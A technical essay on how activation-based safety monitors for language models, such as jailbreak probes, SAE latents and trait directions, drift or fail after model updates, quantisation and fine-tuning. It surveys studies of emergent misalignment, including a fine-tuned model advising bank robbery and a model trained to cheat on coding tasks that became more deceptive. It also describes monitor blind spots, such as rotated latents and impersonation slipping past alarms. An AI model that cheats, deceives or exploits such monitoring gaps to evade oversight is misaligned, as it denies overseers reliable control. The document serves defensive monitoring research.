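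A frozen alarm threshold often flags more harmless prompts than intended, even before the model is updated. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors, four of which use a model's internal signals, on four chat models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from a curated set of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. For one detector, which compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, the rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. A developer who resets a threshold on curated prompts after an update would therefore still get more false alarms than intended on real traffic.

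The overall false-positive rate can also stay near its target while the alarm flags different prompts. In Shire and Kim's study, updating Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini raised the overall rate to only 1.2 times its earlier level, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous, 2.2 times as often. Shire and Kim report that Tsatsos's base-model probes also flagged more harmless but alarming prompts on distilled models. Resetting the threshold on ordinary prompts would barely change either result, because the problem doesn't show up on those prompts. The developer would need to keep a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and measure the false-positive rate on it.

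### Harmful prompts that no longer score high

A reset uses only harmless prompts, so it cannot repair a loss of signal on harmful ones. In the worked example, suppose an update leaves the harmless scores unchanged but lowers the average harmful score from 2 to 1. The alarm still flags 1% of harmless prompts, so the label-free check detects no problem and a reset changes nothing, but the share of harmful prompts caught falls from 37% to 9%. To catch 37% again, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 1.33 and accept about 9,200 false alarms per 100,000 harmless prompts.

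AUC would reveal this failure, since it falls from 0.92 to 0.76, but it is much less sensitive to a loss that affects only one kind of harm. Suppose 5% of the harmful prompts concern one subject, and after the update those prompts score no higher than harmless ones. AUC falls by only 0.02, to 0.90, and overall detection falls from 37% to 35%, even though the alarm now catches only 1% of harmful prompts on that subject.

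To find such a gap, a developer has to rescore labelled harmful prompts of each kind with the updated model and apply the threshold in use. The developer may already have these prompts from training the probe, but small sets give imprecise estimates. With 50 prompts on a subject and a true detection rate of 40%, the measured rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

Detectors can have gaps of this kind even without any update. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on prompts from real users, false-positive rates came closer to their targets, but some detectors caught few prompts from a jailbreak family on which they had a high AUC. Changing the reference prompts improved detection of one family but could lower it for others.

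## What does drift imply for monitors built on labelled features?

A developer can monitor many SAE latents or named directions instead of a single probe, and show reviewers the label of each one that raises an alarm. This kind of monitor can fail in the same ways as a probe, but its labels can also mislead reviewers. A reviewer who sees "request for private data" will act on those words even if the latent now responds to something else.

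### Five failures and their repairs

| What goes wrong after an update | What the operator sees | Check that reveals it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's direction moves away from the latent's | Missed cases, which are hard to notice | AUC on labelled examples | Map the new activations back to the old ones |
| Scores shift relative to the threshold | Many more alarms, or far fewer | Share of stored harmless prompts flagged | Reset the threshold |
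| The feature starts firing on new inputs | Alarms on an unfamiliar kind of text | Reading a fresh sample of alarms | Rewrite the label |
| The feature no longer affects behaviour | Nothing | Amplifying or removing the feature | Drop claims about behaviour from the label |
| Fine-tuning adds a concept that has no label | Nothing | A crosscoder, or an SAE trained on the difference between the two models | Extend or retrain the dictionary, then label the new latents |

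Rotation can harm a latent more than a probe, because a latent stays at zero until the activation extends far enough along its encoder vector. Suppose a concept adds 10 units along that vector and the latent subtracts 8, so it fires at 2. If an update rotates the concept's direction by 30 degrees, only 10 × cos 30° = 8.7 units remain, and the latent fires at 0.7. At 40 degrees, 7.7 units remain and the latent does not fire at all. Lowering the alarm threshold cannot recover a latent that is at zero. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones before encoding them might recover it, but Duan tested that repair on probes, so a developer would have to test it on latents.

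A rise in alarms after an update can mean that all scores have shifted, or that a new kind of text now activates the feature. Resetting the threshold corrects a general shift. But if the feature fires as strongly on the new text as on the old, a higher threshold removes correct alarms along with false ones. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the texts that set off the alarm after the update. This need not take long, because if a tenth of the alarms come from a new kind of text, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰).

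Looking up a latent's existing explanation, as Chopra did on Neuronpedia, cannot show whether the latent has started to fire on something else.

A feature can lose its effect on behaviour without any change in the monitor's alarms. Shire and Kim cite a 2026 experiment in which a harm probe kept its AUC after the model was compressed, but this did not guarantee that the model still refused harmful requests. An alarm based on this probe would still detect such requests, but reviewers could not take it as a sign that the model was about to refuse.

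### Does retraining the dictionary help?

A new concept needs new latents, but the results of Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) give reason for caution about retraining the dictionary to repair old latents that no longer work. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, they trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, each time on text written by the previous version of the same model. Control copies had the same amount of training on ordinary text.

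Relative to the controls, the original dictionary generally worked worse and worse on the models trained on their own text. Training it further on each new version largely restored its reconstructions. In Pythia, probes that used all the latents also recovered, but probes that used only the best one, two or five still did worse than in the control. The information was still there but had spread over more latents. In Gemma, the results varied between layers and measures.

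Gupte and colleagues explain this with a simplified, linear dictionary. Suppose two latents have perpendicular decoder vectors, and a concept activates the first at strength 10 and leaves the second at zero. Retraining could replace the two vectors with a new perpendicular pair, one 45 degrees to each side of the concept's direction. The new pair can rebuild the same activations, so the reconstruction error does not change. But the concept now activates both latents at about 7, and the old label, still attached to one of them, no longer describes what that latent does on its own.

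Their training was much harsher than an ordinary update. By the fifth round, Pythia's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text was 2.1 times the control's, so ordinary fine-tuning may spread concepts less. Even so, a developer who retrains a dictionary should retest all its labels, including those of latents that worked before.

### SAE damage under quantisation

Updates meant to preserve behaviour can still change individual latents. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same text through a full-precision model and several quantised copies, and applied one frozen dictionary to the activations of each. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its activations before and after quantisation had a correlation above 0.9.

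| Bits per weight | Latents surviving, Pythia-70M | Latents surviving, Gemma 2 2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 99% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86% | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | +46.1% |

When quantised to 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than at full precision, yet 19% of its active latents had changed noticeably. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the change in latents. However, the full-precision model's perplexity was 459, or 46 with more context. Both figures are far too high for a model like Gemma 2, so something in the set-up may have disrupted the model before quantisation.

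At 8 bits, these results agree with the same author's probe tests, in which probes barely changed under quantisation. The two seem to conflict at lower precision, but the probe tests used more careful 4-bit methods, while the latent tests used simple rounding. A latent with a correlation below 0.9 can still be useful, and at 6 bits none of Gemma's latents fell below 0.5.

Latents that activate strongly are more likely to survive quantisation. At 6 bits, 92% of the Gemma latents in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% of those in the bottom quarter. Rare latents were not more fragile once Duan accounted for activation strength, which is good news for safety monitoring. A developer could use peak activations to decide which labels to check before quantising a model.

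### An old dictionary that exposed new misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the clearest demonstration that an old dictionary can remain useful after fine-tuning. It studies models that become broadly malicious after training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. One version of GPT-4o, trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

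They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the GPT-4o base model and applied it to the chat model before and after this fine-tuning. The SAE therefore had to remain usable after chat training as well. For each latent, they measured how much its average activation over 44 test prompts changed after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with the 1,000 most promising latents to see which affected misalignment.

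In ordinary text, one of these latents activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. In their main comparison, the rise in its activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

The latent also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially with only 5% bad training data, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared on that test at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent's activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive on other tests.

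This is stronger evidence that an old dictionary remains useful after fine-tuning than that its old labels remain accurate. Wang and colleagues ranked the latents by how much their activation rose in nine misaligned models, and interpreted the important ones afterwards. The coding model and the models trained on mixed data test the label better, because they were not used in the ranking. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting its persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing them with random directions.

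The latent did not catch every problem. It was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though some of these models gave malicious answers. Those answers were often barely coherent. The researchers also note that their fine-tuning was brief and that they already knew which behaviour to look for. They suggest that a developer might need a crosscoder after longer training.

### Why detecting a shift asks less of a label

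The OpenAI monitor compares two models, while most of the monitors discussed so far judge one input at a time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to track latents through reinforcement learning. It measures a latent's drift as the change in its mean activation over N examples:

Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ(after) − (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ(before)

where zᵢ is the latent's strength on example i.

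Averaging over prompts makes a small change much easier to detect. Suppose fine-tuning raises a latent's score by 0.5 on every prompt, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With one prompt per model, the fine-tuned model scores higher than the original with probability Φ(0.5/√2), or 0.64. Averaging over 44 prompts divides the standard deviation by √44, or about 6.6, and raises the probability to 0.99.

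Comparing a latent's activations before and after fine-tuning also cancels some labelling errors. If the "toxic persona" latent fires on questions about war films, it does so both before and after, so subtraction removes the error. To detect a shift, the label therefore only has to describe what changed. A monitor that used the latent to classify single prompts would raise a false alarm on each of those questions.

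However, comparing averages cannot show which conversation is dangerous, and a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a thousand barely changes the average. The average can also rise because the latent now fires on new but harmless text, so a developer needs to know how much the average changes during harmless fine-tuning.

Developers may be able to predict which latents fine-tuning will change. Zhang and colleagues, in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, put worked mathematics solutions into the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B and recorded which latents changed. Of the 100 latents that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most when they fine-tuned the model on those solutions. Those 100 latents accounted for 25% of the total change from fine-tuning. Setting the most changed latents to zero quickly lowered the model's mathematics accuracy, while zeroing random latents did not. A developer could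 use the same method before training to decide which labels will need rechecking.

### Seven directions chosen in advance

Named directions can track such shifts too. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used directions for character traits to monitor, predict and reduce the personality changes that fine-tuning causes. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues extended the idea to seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

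They computed each direction before fine-tuning, as the difference between the chat model's activations when instructed to show the trait and when instructed to show the opposite. During training, they regularly ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each direction. A small statistical model, fitted on four training datasets, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements.

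The monitor was tested on three other datasets and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A checkpoint, which is a version of a model saved during training, counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
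| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The miss rate depended on which directions the monitor used. With seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9%. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For Llama, harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the predicted rate of misalignment was 21% as high. The monitor flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints in that test.

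The weak SAE result is compatible with OpenAI's because the SAE monitor did not use labels or select latents by steering. It had to learn which latents mattered from only four training datasets, which is difficult with so many inputs.

The trait names also need careful interpretation. Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating the seven scores as separate measurements of seven behaviours, and the traits that mattered most differed between models. A trait's direction can also depend on when researchers extract it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors change throughout pretraining, mostly early on, and that different directions correspond to different versions of a persona. For example, sadism became a larger part of the "evil" persona early in its development.

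The monitor is more useful for saving work than for early warning. In 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test in 16, earlier in 4 and later in 4. It also has the threshold problem that affects probes. When applied to full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, it kept an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93 but missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On the larger Qwen2.5 14B, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers refitted it on that model's own training runs, after which it missed 16%. Refitting did not make the monitor reliable when the starting model was already misaligned, because measuring a shift requires a sound starting model.

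### What laboratories do

Published accounts of what labs do are incomplete. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (released in 2026), Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, with feature labels that include "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Using a post-training snapshot avoids the largest change, from base model to chat model. But a snapshot can differ from the released model, so the labels may still have to remain accurate through some further training.

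Anthropic's system card for that model also has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b* of the outside summary, the company used SAE features to watch for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, among other things. The system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 describes SAE features as practical tools for investigating behaviour.

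Researchers usually start with transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, identify important features that are active in them, and then reuse those features, according to Der, Kamath and Thompson's *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*. Each feature then has some support from a real case, though a later model update can still change when the feature fires.

Some dictionaries apply to more than one version of a model, as OpenAI's persona study shows. Google's open Gemma Scope suite mainly contains dictionaries for base models, with some for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

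The clearest public case of activation monitors in a product is Google's. According to Shire and Kim, Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the misuse probes deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. These probes are trained for a chosen purpose and are not labelled SAE latents. Shire and Kim say their study assumes that the model is replaced while the probe stays frozen, so their results do not show that Google or any other company leaves its probes unchanged.

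Training a model against a frozen monitor can also invalidate the monitor, although in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a freshly trained probe could still detect the monitored property.

### "Request for private data" after an update

Suppose a chat model has an alarm based on an SAE latent labelled "request for private data". The alarm flags 20 of 2,000 stored harmless prompts and catches 60% of a set of labelled requests, such as "Find my ex-wife's new address". The developer then fine-tunes the model for customer service at an online shop, where it can also search the customer database. The developer has good reason to recheck the label, since Duan's most fragile monitor was the one for private data. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, the share of cases that monitor caught fell by a median of 14 percentage points after an update.

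The developer first runs the stored prompts through the new model. AUC has fallen only from 0.97 to 0.94, so the latent still ranks most prompts correctly. If AUC had fallen to 0.85 and the alarms were of the usual kind, the developer would try mapping the new activations back to the old ones.

The alarm now flags 90 harmless prompts instead of 20. When the developer reads the alarms, the 70 new ones are all from customers asking about their own records, as in "What address do you have for me?" The count alone could suggest a shifted threshold, but raising the threshold would not separate these questions from real requests, because they score about as high. A threshold high enough to bring false alarms back to 20 would remove about seven in ten of the new ones, but it would also remove about seven in ten of the correct alarms, reducing detection from 60% to about 17%.

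The developer instead changes the label to "question about someone's personal details" and adds a second feature that recognises customers asking about their own accounts. Questions that activate both features no longer raise an alarm, so somebody who pretends to be the customer could now avoid it. The developer therefore collects examples of impersonation and measures detection on them separately.

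Next, the developer tests the latent's effect by suppressing it. Before the update, this made the model answer many requests that it would otherwise have refused. Now it changes almost nothing, so refusals must depend on something else. The alarm still works, but the developer has to delete the claim in the reviewers' instructions that the model normally refuses when this latent fires.

None of these checks covers the database. The model can now look up a customer's address during a task even if nobody asked for it, and the old dictionary may have no latent for that. The developer trains a small SAE on the difference between the old and new activations, finds a latent that fires when the model searches for a person by name, and labels it "looks up a named customer". Most such searches are legitimate, so before using the latent in an alarm, the developer has to test whether it fires differently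 on illegitimate ones.
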